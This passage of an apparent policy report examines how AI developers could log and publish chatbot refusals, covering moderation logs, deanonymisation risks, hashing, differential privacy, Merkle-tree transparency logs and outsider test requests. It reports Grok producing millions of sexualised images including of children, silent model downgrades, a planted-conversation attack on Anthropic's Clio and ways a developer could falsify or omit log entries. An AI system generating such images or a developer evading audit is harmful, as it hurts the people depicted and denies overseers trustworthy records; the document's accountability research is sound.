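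Wikipedia was the only one of the first 17 platforms classed as very large that filed nothing in the EU database's first 100 days, according to Trujillo and colleagues. This may be because volunteers make most of its moderation decisions. Wikipedia's own logs are still much more useful for checking a decision than most of what the other 16 platforms submitted.

Reddit keeps a log of moderators' actions in each community, but normally only the moderators can read it. Some communities publish theirs by giving a special account permission to read the log and post it as a public feed. Reddit's software writes each entry, which identifies the moderator or automatic tool, the action and the post. No official body checks these logs, but community members can follow an entry to the discussion it came from, and for years researchers could look up many removed posts in Pushshift, an independent archive.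 In 2023, Reddit severely restricted the data access that such archives relied on.

*Through the Looking Glass*, a 2020 study by Juneja, Rama Subramanian and Mitra, used these feeds to collect logs from 204 communities over five months, including more than half a million removals. Many communities had set an automatic tool to remove posts from newcomers with low scores, or posts that contained words on a hidden list. The communities did not mention these practices in their published rules or notify users of the removals. The researchers had to compare individual log entries with the rules to discover this, which a total count of removals would not have revealed. Communities that publish their logs are presumably more open than most, so hidden rules may be at least as common elsewhere.

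Lumen, a research project at Harvard, archives demands to remove material from the internet. Most are copyright complaints that companies such as Google have received and chosen to share. Lumen removes personal details from the notices. Nobody verifies the claims before publication, but a notice usually identifies the original work and the address of the alleged copy, so a researcher can compare the two if the page is still up.

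*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, used a random sample from about 108 million removal requests in Lumen, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine over six months. In 4.2% of the sample, the material clearly did not match the work it was supposed to have copied, which implies roughly 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. More than a quarter of the sample raised other questions about validity.

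Lumen depends on companies to share notices voluntarily. Twitter, now X, stopped doing so in April 2023, and researchers lost a source that no law required the company to provide. The archive has also had to limit public access to full web addresses, because people could use them to find the material that others want removed.

### Explanations and later behaviour

A log entry that gives a reason might help users as well as researchers, because a user who learns which rule they broke could avoid breaking it again. Most of the evidence on this comes from Reddit. One of the main studies, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. It identified posts that moderators had removed, checked whether the user had received an explanation, and used regression models to relate explanations to the user's later posts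 and removals.

Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed by moderators. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for an AI developer that could never have staff explain every refusal. But the study was observational. Moderators may have given explanations mainly to users who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and those users might have behaved better anyway.

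In a companion study, Jhaver and others surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. That is a reason to explain decisions even if explanations have no effect on later violations.

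There is stronger causal evidence for a related practice, showing users the rules before they post. In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias studied 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community and placed a comment stating the rules at the top of some of them, chosen at random. The comment raised newcomers' compliance by about eight percentage points. The experiment did not test explanations for removals.

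Explanations may also affect people who see them given to others. In 2024 Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities over 13 months. Users who had seen an explanation given to someone else later posted more than similar users who had not. Other users don't see a chatbot's explanation, so developers who want them to learn from it would have to publish examples.

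### The missing pieces in a private chat

The most informative of these records let readers see the item, the rule and a second source. Urban and colleagues could open the page cited in a copyright notice, Juneja and colleagues could check a removal against the community's written rules, and West and Lee could compare the deletion log with the rest of Wikipedia.

The item is the hardest of the three to provide for a private chat. A developer can't put users' conversations online, and even a short entry without the text might identify someone. The developer could let a limited group read the conversations, much as Wikipedia lets its administrators read deleted pages. But Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators, and they don't work for the organisation that runs the site. A few reviewers chosen by the developer would be a weaker check.

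The rule behind a refusal is easier to name when a filter blocks the request than when the model itself refuses. A filter already has a defined subject, such as hacking tools, and the developer could add the relevant policy clause and the version in force. A refusal written by the model doesn't identify a rule, and any reason it gives may not be what caused the refusal. The developer would have to assign a rule afterwards, perhaps with an automated judge, and the log should mark that rule as inferred.

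The developer's own half-yearly report could be a second source, and the EU studies show that comparing even two records from the same company can expose serious errors. Users' records would be more independent. A person can save a conversation in which the chatbot refused, and a business that uses the model through an API can store every response, including the field that shows whether a filter blocked it. If a few hundred businesses compared their own counts with the developer's entries, they could notice missing refusals without showing anyone their conversations, but they could not detect silent downgrades this way.

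## Protecting users whose requests are logged

The time, language and subject of a refused request can be enough to identify the user, even in an itemised log without names or conversation text.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of its users' searches for researchers. According to *Public Comments* (2006), the World Privacy Forum's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, the data included 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced the account names with numbers, so anyone could read all of user 4417749's searches from those months without knowing who the user was.

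New York Times reporters identified one of the users within days. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* quotes their article, which mentions the user's searches for landscapers in Lilburn, a small city in Georgia. The reporters compared the searches with phone listings and found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who let them publish her name. AOL had withdrawn the search data by then, but other people had copied it and it is still online.

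The reporters were able to identify Arnold because the account number let them put her searches together. Her search for a landscaper would not have identified her on its own. A refusal log would raise the same problem, since readers would want some kind of account number to tell whether fifty attempts came from one user or fifty.

A public log could expose users even if it left out the text of their requests. Suppose an entry reads "14 March, 02:40. Category: eating disorders. Language: Faroese." About 55,000 people live in the Faroe Islands, and few of them use a chatbot at that hour. A father who heard his daughter typing that night might recognise her from the entry alone. If the entry included an account number, he could also look up all her other refused requests.

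### Identifying chatbot users from their words

Several studies from 2026 suggest that it would be unsafe for the developer to publish the conversations, even with the names taken out. Readers could judge refusals much better if they had those conversations.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from two public collections, WildChat (general chatbot use) and SWE-Chat (programmers working with AI agents). They treated the users who wrote the older conversations as known and tried to identify who wrote the newest quarter. Their software turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then matched each anonymous conversation with the most similar known one.

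The researchers set the matching threshold so that the software wrongly matched no more than 10% of people with no earlier record. Among users who had an earlier record, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% in SWE-Chat and up to about 10% in WildChat. Random guessing would identify at most 5% and 1%, respectively. The SWE-Chat result comes from only about 30 people, who also had far more conversations to compare than the WildChat users. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, and half of its conversations had 45 words or fewer from the user.

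Rewriting the text to disguise personal details and style made little difference. One reason is that a user counted as identified if the software matched any of their conversations, so the disguise had to work on every one. The attacker in this study was an AI company that already held conversations linked to the same people's names. A stranger reading a public log would not normally have those, although an employer or a former partner might.

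A stranger can try to identify a user by searching the web. Anthropic published interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent the interviews of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. In their experiments, the agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

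Scientists who describe published work are unusually easy to identify. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other occupations, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). The number of missed matches is unknown because Anthropic did not release the interviewees' identities. A refused request usually reveals less than an interview, but a developer may refuse millions of requests, so even a much lower match rate could expose thousands of people.

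Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles, so that they could check the answers. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that AI agents had identified. At least one agent still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the agents' average accuracy, but a developer that did this to a refusal log would be falsifying the evidence.

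### Removing or hashing the text

Removing the text altogether prevents these attacks, but it also removes the facts that readers need to judge a refusal. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is fatal. The user may have said they were a nurse checking a patient's chart, or that they had just written a goodbye note. The log would record either conversation as "self-harm, refused". The details that show whether a refusal was right, such as the user's job or illness, could often identify the user.

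A developer could record some of these facts in fixed terms, for example "user stated a professional purpose: yes". This would be safer than publishing the user's words, but readers would have to trust whoever filled in the field.

Another option is hashing, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft format for refusal records, requires developers to store a hash of each prompt and never the prompt itself.

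An attacker who can guess a prompt's wording can find it in the log without reversing the hash. For example, they can hash "how do I get an abortion in Texas" and search the log for the result. A laptop can hash 200 phrasings for each of the 50 states, or 10,000 guesses, in a fraction of a second. This works on short questions and prompts copied from websites, but not on long, rambling prompts.

Kamimura acknowledges the problem and suggests restricting access to the log, limiting how fast people can query it and deleting old entries. None of these would work for a public log that people can download. A better defence is to add a long random value to each prompt before hashing it and keep the value secret. Nobody without the value could then test a guess at the prompt. The developer could give the value to the user who wrote the prompt, who could then use it to prove that a particular entry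 was theirs.

A reader cannot tell from the hash whether the refusal was justified, whether or not the hash includes a secret value. The hash also does not hide the rest of the entry, and Kamimura warns that timestamps can reveal a person's habits and that session numbers link their requests.

### Suppressing small groups

A developer that publishes only totals can leave out those that cover very few people. Anthropic Insights, Anthropic's tool for sorting conversations by topic, drops any group that falls below a minimum number of conversations or accounts.

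Readers can sometimes work out a number withheld from a table by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If the published table shows that 70% were low and 29% were medium, the one remaining conversation must have been high. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it also reveals something about an identifiable person or small group. A developer can prevent the subtraction by hiding a second category, but then readers lose another figure.

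Suppressing small counts also conflicts with accountability, because the smallest categories may be the most serious. A table that omitted counts below 50 would leave out three users who sought help with a nerve agent in six months, but include thousands of refused requests for jokes. Listing police referrals by country would cause the same problem, because most countries would probably have only one or two. Merging small categories keeps the cases in the total but hides what they were.

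Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after outside testers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. That will improve privacy but also hide more of the rare events.

### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy is a way of publishing totals with a mathematical limit on what they can reveal about any one person. The developer adds a random number, called noise, to each count. The limit comes from comparing two versions of the data that differ by one person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, which in its simplest form requires that, for every possible published result:

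probability of the result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without the person

The same must hold with the two versions swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain user is in the "hacking tools" count, the published figure can raise that to about 15% at most, whatever else the neighbour knows.

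The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. Its spread depends on a single number:

scale = maximum entries per person / ε

The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 1.4 times the scale. If each person can add only one entry and ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the typical error is about 3.

An error of 3 makes no practical difference to a figure like the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. It is less than 0.001% of the total, and Anthropic's rounding to the nearest thousand already causes larger errors. But the same error makes a count of 3 useless, because the published number could easily be 0 or 6. A category with no cases would show 3 or more over a tenth of the time.

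If one user can add many entries, the noise has to be large enough to hide all of them. With up to 50 refusals per person, the noise scale rises from 2 to 100 and the typical error rises to about 141. The count of 398,000 would still be accurate to within a small fraction of 1%, but a count of 500 would typically be off by more than a quarter.

A developer can avoid this by counting accounts instead of refusals, so that each person again adds at most one to a category's count. Or it can count at most five refusals per person, which cuts the typical error to 14. The total would then omit every refusal after a person's fifth, and the undercount would be worst in categories where a few people repeatedly make requests that are refused. With either method, the developer also has to allow for people who appear in several categories of the same table.

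The protection weakens with each report because the values of ε add up. After ten half-yearly reports at ε = 0.5, the total is 5 and the factor has risen from 1.65 to 148. In the worst case, the neighbour could go from 10% to 94% certain about a user who was counted in every report.

Adding noise to published figures can also hide mistakes. In Anthropic's child-safety figures for early 2026, the three categories add up to 254 less than the stated total. If Anthropic had added noise with a typical error of 3 to each of the four figures, the gap would still clearly be too large for noise to explain. With a typical error of 141, noise alone could easily produce it.

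Differential privacy cannot protect an ordinary itemised log. It hides whether any one person is in the data, whereas such a log is supposed to show individual decisions.

### Summaries that hide the conversations

Counts of refusals cannot show what people were asking for. Anthropic and Google have each built a tool that describes large numbers of conversations by topic without showing anyone the text.

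Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, has Claude read each conversation in a sample and answer a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Claude is instructed to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops the small groups. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a further automated check looks for private information.

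In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies with the tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the Oxford group's early finding that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Outsiders could therefore use the tool to study refusals, including what reasons Claude gives or how often the user had mentioned a professional purpose.

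Clio's privacy protections depend on Claude following its instructions and on several checks not failing at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Clio* that personal details might get past more than one stage. They also warned that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

Before releasing the 2026 data, Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from it. The team failed, although it found the link to the open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute how much this proves. They tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that someone who planted conversations in the data could make the summaries reveal a particular user's illness.

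Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely impractical, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a huge amount of traffic, and the dates of a study stay secret until it is over. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know enough about a study to target it, and that the audit left this out. Peter Kairouz, one of the three, also helped develop Google's rival tool. Random sampling does make the attack harder, and nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system. Still, this protection depends partly on how much traffic Claude has and on who knows about a study, and readers of the results can't check either.

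Google's tool, Urania, uses differential privacy throughout. It groups similar conversations using a method that adds noise, then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. A language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model writes each summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee holds even if the model ignores its instructions, because private details never reach the summary stage. However, a summary made from keywords is likely to be vaguer than one made from the conversations themselves.

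Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. They kept to an extremely strict total ε of at most 0.04, and nobody looked at an image or a prompt. But the guarantee, as they describe it, covers each conversation, not each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the sample, the limit would be 50 × 0.04 = 2, and the factor would rise from 1.04 to 7.4. Anyone adapting the method for refusals would need to protect whole accounts, because otherwise the people filters stop most often would have the weakest protection.

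With either tool, outsiders have to trust the company to choose a fair sample and run the software as described, and they have to trust the AI's labels. Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, and that its tool tends to "assume the worst". For example, it might describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers asked whether each refusal was justified, Claude would be judging its own refusals, and the researchers would have no text to check its answers against. They could first test the question on a public collection such as WildChat, as the three groups did, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

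The company also decides what to hold back. Anthropic removed or redacted less than 5% of the material in each study, mainly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It had a good reason to withhold these, since abusers could learn from them, but those conversations are also some of the best evidence of how well the safeguards work.

### The effect on what people ask

Some people might avoid sensitive questions if they knew that a company recorded its refusals. No study in this area has tested that directly, but several have found that people hold back when they think someone may read their conversations.

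In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine of the women interviewed about using chatbots for sexual and reproductive health worried that the government could see their conversations. They feared, for instance, that a system might flag a question about abortion as criminal because of certain words or the user's location. Others expected no special treatment. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, found users who described their problems to ChatGPT only in general terms so that nobody could read the details.

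In an experiment reported in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants felt freer to disclose things to a chatbot that told them it would not remember the conversation. The difference shrank once they had got used to the chatbot by telling it factual things, so the effect of a warning about logging might fade too. The experiment measured how people felt about talking to the chatbot, not whether they would avoid a question they needed to ask.

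People in danger have the most at stake. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) cites research in which fear of forced intervention led people to hide suicidal thoughts from their doctors. A person who expects a record of a refusal to lead to a police visit might hide such thoughts from a chatbot too.

Defenders of publication can reply that developers already hold these records and may pass some of them to the police. Cheon and colleagues read 27 policy documents from six US companies and found that none disclosed exactly which facts lead to a referral, or whether the company would tell the user afterwards. Users therefore already have reason to worry about surveillance. Publishing a total of 41,200 blocked requests adds almost nothing to their risk, and publishing the number of referrals might reassure users who think police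 see every alarming message.

This reply is convincing for totals but weaker for itemised logs. Cheon and colleagues use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that passing information to a new recipient needs its own justification. A user may accept that OpenAI stores a conversation but still object to a neighbour finding a trace of it in a public log.

A logging requirement could also create new records. To log refusals written by the model itself, the developer would have to label each conversation, perhaps as "abortion, refused", and keep the label for as long as the rules require. Police with a warrant could then ask for every user whose conversations have that label, which would be much easier than searching millions of chats. A developer could reduce this risk by labelling only a random sample of conversations, removing the account numbers once it had the totals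 and deleting the labels soon afterwards.

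## Checking that a log is complete and unaltered

A developer that keeps a refusal log can rewrite entries, delete them, or stop recording one kind of request, because it controls the computers that hold the log. A cryptographic method already used in web security can expose rewritten and deleted entries, but detecting requests that the developer never recorded is much harder.

### Merkle trees

Changing one letter of a text changes its hash. A developer could therefore publish a hash of its whole log every night, and anyone who later received a copy of the log could hash it and compare the result with the published hash. One altered entry would cause a mismatch. But a reader would need the entire log to check a single entry, which is impractical if the log has millions of entries and impossible if most of them are confidential.

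A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has eight entries, and the third records that a chatbot refused the phone spyware request. The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains:

h12 = hash(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = hash(h12, h34), and likewise h5678

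root = hash(h1234, h5678)

The log's operator publishes the root with a digital signature, so it cannot later deny having done so.

The user needs only three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, to check that the refusal is in the log. These make up an inclusion proof. Combining h3 with h4 gives h34, combining that with h12 gives h1234, and combining that with h5678 gives a root. If this root matches the signed one, the refusal is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes.

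If the developer later changed the third entry from "refused" to "answered", h3, h34, h1234 and the root would all change. The new root would not match the one the developer had already signed for the eight entries.

The operator can also use a consistency proof to show that a growing log still contains its old entries. When a log grows from 8 to 16 entries, the old root becomes the hash of the left half of the new tree. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and anyone who kept the old root can check whether the two hashes combine to produce the new root.

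The entries can stay private. A developer could publish one signed root a day, which would reveal nothing useful about anyone's conversations, and show the entries only to auditors. The auditors could then confirm that these were the same records the developer had committed to at the time.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. If an authority mistakenly gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's web address, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

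As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers can reject certificates that lack one. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request, and anyone with a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof from the log's operator. If the operator can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence that the log is faulty. The logs make a bad certificate much harder to hide, though they don't stop an authority from issuing it.

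Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of Certificate Transparency logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log issued timestamps for certificates that it never added. Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security breach and most of the others to the way the logs stored or merged entries, so checks on these logs have mostly exposed accidents.

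In May 2023 Ayer reported that a single bit had accidentally flipped in one entry of a log with more than 65 million. DigiCert (2023), which ran the log, explained that correcting the entry would produce a root that didn't match the ones it had already signed, so it had to retire the log. A developer with a refusal log of this kind could not edit an entry when a user won an appeal and would have to add a new one instead.

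A public log is also of little use if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address used by the internet company Cloudflare, without permission. Cloudflare, which runs Certificate Transparency logs itself, learned of them from other people's reports, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, the company admitted that it had "failed three times": its system didn't raise alerts for this type of certificate, its filters were inadequate, and it had left alerts off for some domains because there were too many to review.

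Fewer people would be motivated to check a refusal log than a certificate log. A bank has a lasting interest in certificates that bear its name, but someone whose request a chatbot refused has little reason to look up the entry six months later.

AI refusal logs also have no equivalent of the web browser. A certificate is worthless if browsers reject it for not being logged, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every one they issue. A refusal works just as well whether or not the developer logs it. The closest substitute might be a business that uses a model through an API and whose contract requires a receipt with every response.

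Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different people. Suppose a developer recorded 50 answers as refusals in the regulator's copy but not in the copy it showed users. Each copy would pass its own checks, and the regulator and users would discover the deception only if they compared signed roots. This would be harder to do if an outside organization ran the log, because the developer would need its help. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that certification authorities already rely on outside operators, partly because running a log is a lot of work.

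### Kamimura's draft format for refusals

Kamimura's draft, which uses hashed prompts, applies this method to refusals. The draft (revision 04, October 2026) is an individual proposal posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's standards, but it is not a standard. It builds on SCITT, a general design the Task Force published in June 2026 for signing statements and registering them in public logs.

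The draft sets out the following steps:

1. The system receives a request. Before any safety check begins, it writes an ATTEMPT entry with an ID, the time, the type of input and a hash of the prompt.
2. The safety checks run, and the system refuses the request, produces something or breaks down.
3. The system writes exactly one outcome, which cites the ID of the ATTEMPT. The outcome is DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for produced content or ERROR for a breakdown.
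4. The developer signs both entries and registers them with a transparency log, which returns a receipt for each.

If the system logged nothing until after the safety check, the developer could record only the requests the system had handled well. Logging an ATTEMPT before the check makes a missing outcome visible. The previous revision claimed that this order "prevents" selective logging. In revision 04, Kamimura claims only that it makes some selective logging detectable, which is more accurate.

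A DENY entry can include a risk category, a score, a reason and whether a person was involved. These are all optional, so a developer could follow the draft without explaining any of its refusals.

The format also suits the spyware conversation badly. A classifier flagged the request to Fable 5 and Opus answered instead, so the system would probably record a GENERATE entry, which has no standard field for the model that answered. The ATTEMPT entry can name a model, but the system writes it before the check, so it would name Fable 5. The silent downgrades of June 2026 would also have been GENERATE entries, indistinguishable from those for ordinary answers.

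Successful appeals are also hard to record, because the developer can't add a second outcome to an attempt that already has one. Developers may add their own fields, which would solve some of these problems but make different companies' logs harder to compare.

### The completeness rule

Every ATTEMPT in the log must have exactly one outcome. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests in an hour, refuses 30, produces content for 960 and breaks down on 10:

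attempts = denials + generations + errors

1,000 = 30 + 960 + 10

If someone deletes five of the DENY entries, the outcomes add up to 995 instead of 1,000, and an auditor can see which five attempts have no outcome. An outcome without an attempt would suggest that somebody invented it or that the logging failed. The auditor has to match the entries one by one, because mistakes can cancel out in the total. If one attempt has two outcomes and another has none, the total is still 1,000.

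Now suppose that 20 of the 960 generations were sexual images of real people, and that the developer deletes those 20 entries together with their attempts:

980 = 30 + 940 + 10

The totals still add up, and every remaining attempt has one outcome. Kamimura acknowledges this and explains that an auditor can detect such a deletion only if something, such as the transparency log, fixes the full set of entries. In this example, the log's operator would have signed a root for 2,000 entries, and the remaining 1,960 could not reproduce it.

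The Merkle tree protects only the entries already added to it. Kamimura suggests registering entries once a day for voluntary use, at intervals of minutes for developers with a legal duty to keep records, and at intervals of seconds for the strictest use. Daily registration would give the developer up to a day to remove embarrassing pairs without leaving a trace. Even immediate registration doesn't help if the system bypasses logging and never writes an ATTEMPT, which Kamimura acknowledges the method cannot detect.

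The rule doesn't test whether the labels are true either. A developer that wanted its model to look less restrictive could record 25 of its 30 refusals as errors, and the total would still be 1,000 (5 + 960 + 35). Even if all 30 were labelled honestly, the log would show that the developer had recorded 30 refusals and when, but not whether any of them was correct.

Nobody outside Kamimura's own organisation is known to have implemented the format. The organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has checked whether it follows the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted these records as evidence.

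### The Grok images of January 2026

Kamimura cites a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the reason for the draft. From late December 2025, large numbers of people asked Grok's account on the social network X to undress women and children in photos, and it posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

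CCDH, the group that tested OpenAI's complaints form, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. About 65% were sexualised, and 101 of those showed children. This implied more than three million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 of children.

Kamimura argues that outsiders could not verify whether Grok was refusing anything or whether the company's safeguards worked. This is only partly true, because the requests and images on X were public and outsiders could measure the failure within days without a log. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), dated 5 January, already covered more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests.

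Kamimura's argument is stronger for Grok's app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. Reuters had to test the private chatbot directly, so nine of its reporters uploaded photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, saying that the person pictured had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

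The reporters could not always tell why the other 24 requests to Grok had failed. Only seven replies called the request inappropriate. In other cases, they got no reply, a generic error message, or pictures of a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Under Kamimura's format, a silent failure could be logged as DENY or ERROR, and a picture of the wrong person would be logged as GENERATE, even if the same safeguard had caused them all. A log would have explained the failures only if xAI had labelled the entries honestly.

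A log of this type would also have been a poor way to discover the scandal. It would have contained millions of GENERATE entries for the public account, each with a hash in place of the prompt and, at most, a hash of the image. Nobody could have told from the hashes that the images were sexual. The log would mainly have been useful for testing a claim by the company that it had refused such requests.

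A log can also omit an entire service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its platform every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although X had integrated it into the platform. If X had treated Grok as a separate product and kept a perfect log of its other decisions, that log would have passed every check described so far.

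### Sabey's signed test attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual draft, describes a different approach, in which the operator of a system attacks it with a published set of tests and signs the results. The draft covers software that controls what AI agents may do, such as which agent can approve a change to the rules, rather than a chatbot's refusals. But a developer could test a chatbot in a similar way, and the record would contain no users' conversations.

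For each test, the operator sets up a fresh, isolated copy of the system and attempts something forbidden, such as an illegal change to the rules. The published record includes the system's exact error message and every event it logged during the attempt. If the safeguard worked, the event that would have marked a successful change is absent. If the safeguard failed, the operator has to publish the result as an "unexpected pass". Anyone with the operator's public key can check the record's signature and events without contacting the operator.

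A dishonest operator might run the tests once, get a perfect result, and publish it again every week under a new date. Sabey guards against this with a seed, a 64-character string that should be new for each run. A published formula turns the seed into the ID numbers used in the tests and the order of some steps. Readers can repeat the calculation and see whether the events match. Last week's events have IDs derived from last week's seed, so they fail the check against a new seed.

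The seed doesn't stop other kinds of cheating. The operator chooses the seed, runs the tests and signs the results, and Sabey acknowledges that operators attest to their own runs. The signature doesn't show that the tested copy was the version customers use. The results also don't cover what the system did between runs.

An operator could also throw away a bad run and repeat it. Sabey recommends deriving each seed from the previous published result, which makes it hard to alter a series of results later but wouldn't expose a discarded run, because that run would never have joined the series. This would be a bigger weakness for a chatbot than for software with fixed rules, because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Sabey plans to let independent testers run the attacks and add their own signatures, and to have the record identify the exact version tested, but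 the current draft includes neither.

### Test requests from outsiders

Outsiders can check for unlogged events by sending requests through ordinary accounts, noting what happens, and later looking for each event in the log.

Suppose the developer leaves out a share f of all events at random. Any one test has a probability of 1 − f of being in the log, so the probability that all n tests are there is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability that at least one is missing is therefore:

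probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of events are missing from the log, 300 test requests will reveal a gap about 95% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With only 20 test requests, the chance is 18%. If a small fraction f of events is missing, testers need about 3/f requests for a 95% chance of finding a gap, or about 3,000 requests when 0.1% of events are missing.

Detecting a given percentage gap takes no more tests in a large log than in a small one, but the same percentage means more missing events in the large log. On a service that handles 100 million requests, a 1% gap is a million events, and 300 tests would miss a gap of that size one time in twenty.

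A developer with something to hide would probably omit particular kinds of events rather than a random selection. Suppose it omitted everything about hacking, and hacking made up 0.5% of requests. If testers copied the ordinary mix of traffic, 300 tests would have a 78% chance of revealing the omission, while a single test about hacking would be certain to reveal it. Testers should spread their requests across subjects, languages, products and times of day. Missing harmful answers are the hardest to test for, because a tester has to obtain one first, as the Reuters reporters did.

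The formula also assumes that the developer can't recognise the testers. If the developer recognises 270 of the 300 tests and logs them all, only the other 30 are informative, and the chance of detecting a 1% gap drops to 26%. Hundreds of strange requests from one new account would be easy to spot. Volunteers who checked the log for their own real conversations would be much harder to identify.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, already runs test accounts, though not to check logs. Ofcom announced in its *Transparency notice* (2023), which has been updated several times, that it would research X and Grok in February and March 2026 using accounts it managed. Ofcom said it would use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom" where necessary for its compliance checks on a small number of platforms from summer 2026. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Grok, SnapMyAI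 and Talkie using accounts of fictional teenagers and adults. The findings are due soon after the end of 2026.

Testers also need a way to find their own entries. The developer could give every user an entry ID and a signed receipt with each response. Without a receipt, a tester whose entry was missing could not prove that the developer had received the request.

CCDH had this problem when it tested OpenAI's complaints form, as described earlier. The only reply to its 20 reports came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had recorded all 20 and ignored most of them, or had lost some. They would have known if OpenAI had given each report a reference number they could look up.

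Organisations that reported suspected hate and terrorist content to X had the same difficulty. They told Ofcom (2026) that they didn't know whether X was receiving their reports or acting on them. X has since agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, but if it sends only totals, these organisations still won't be able to trace their own reports.

### Independent auditors

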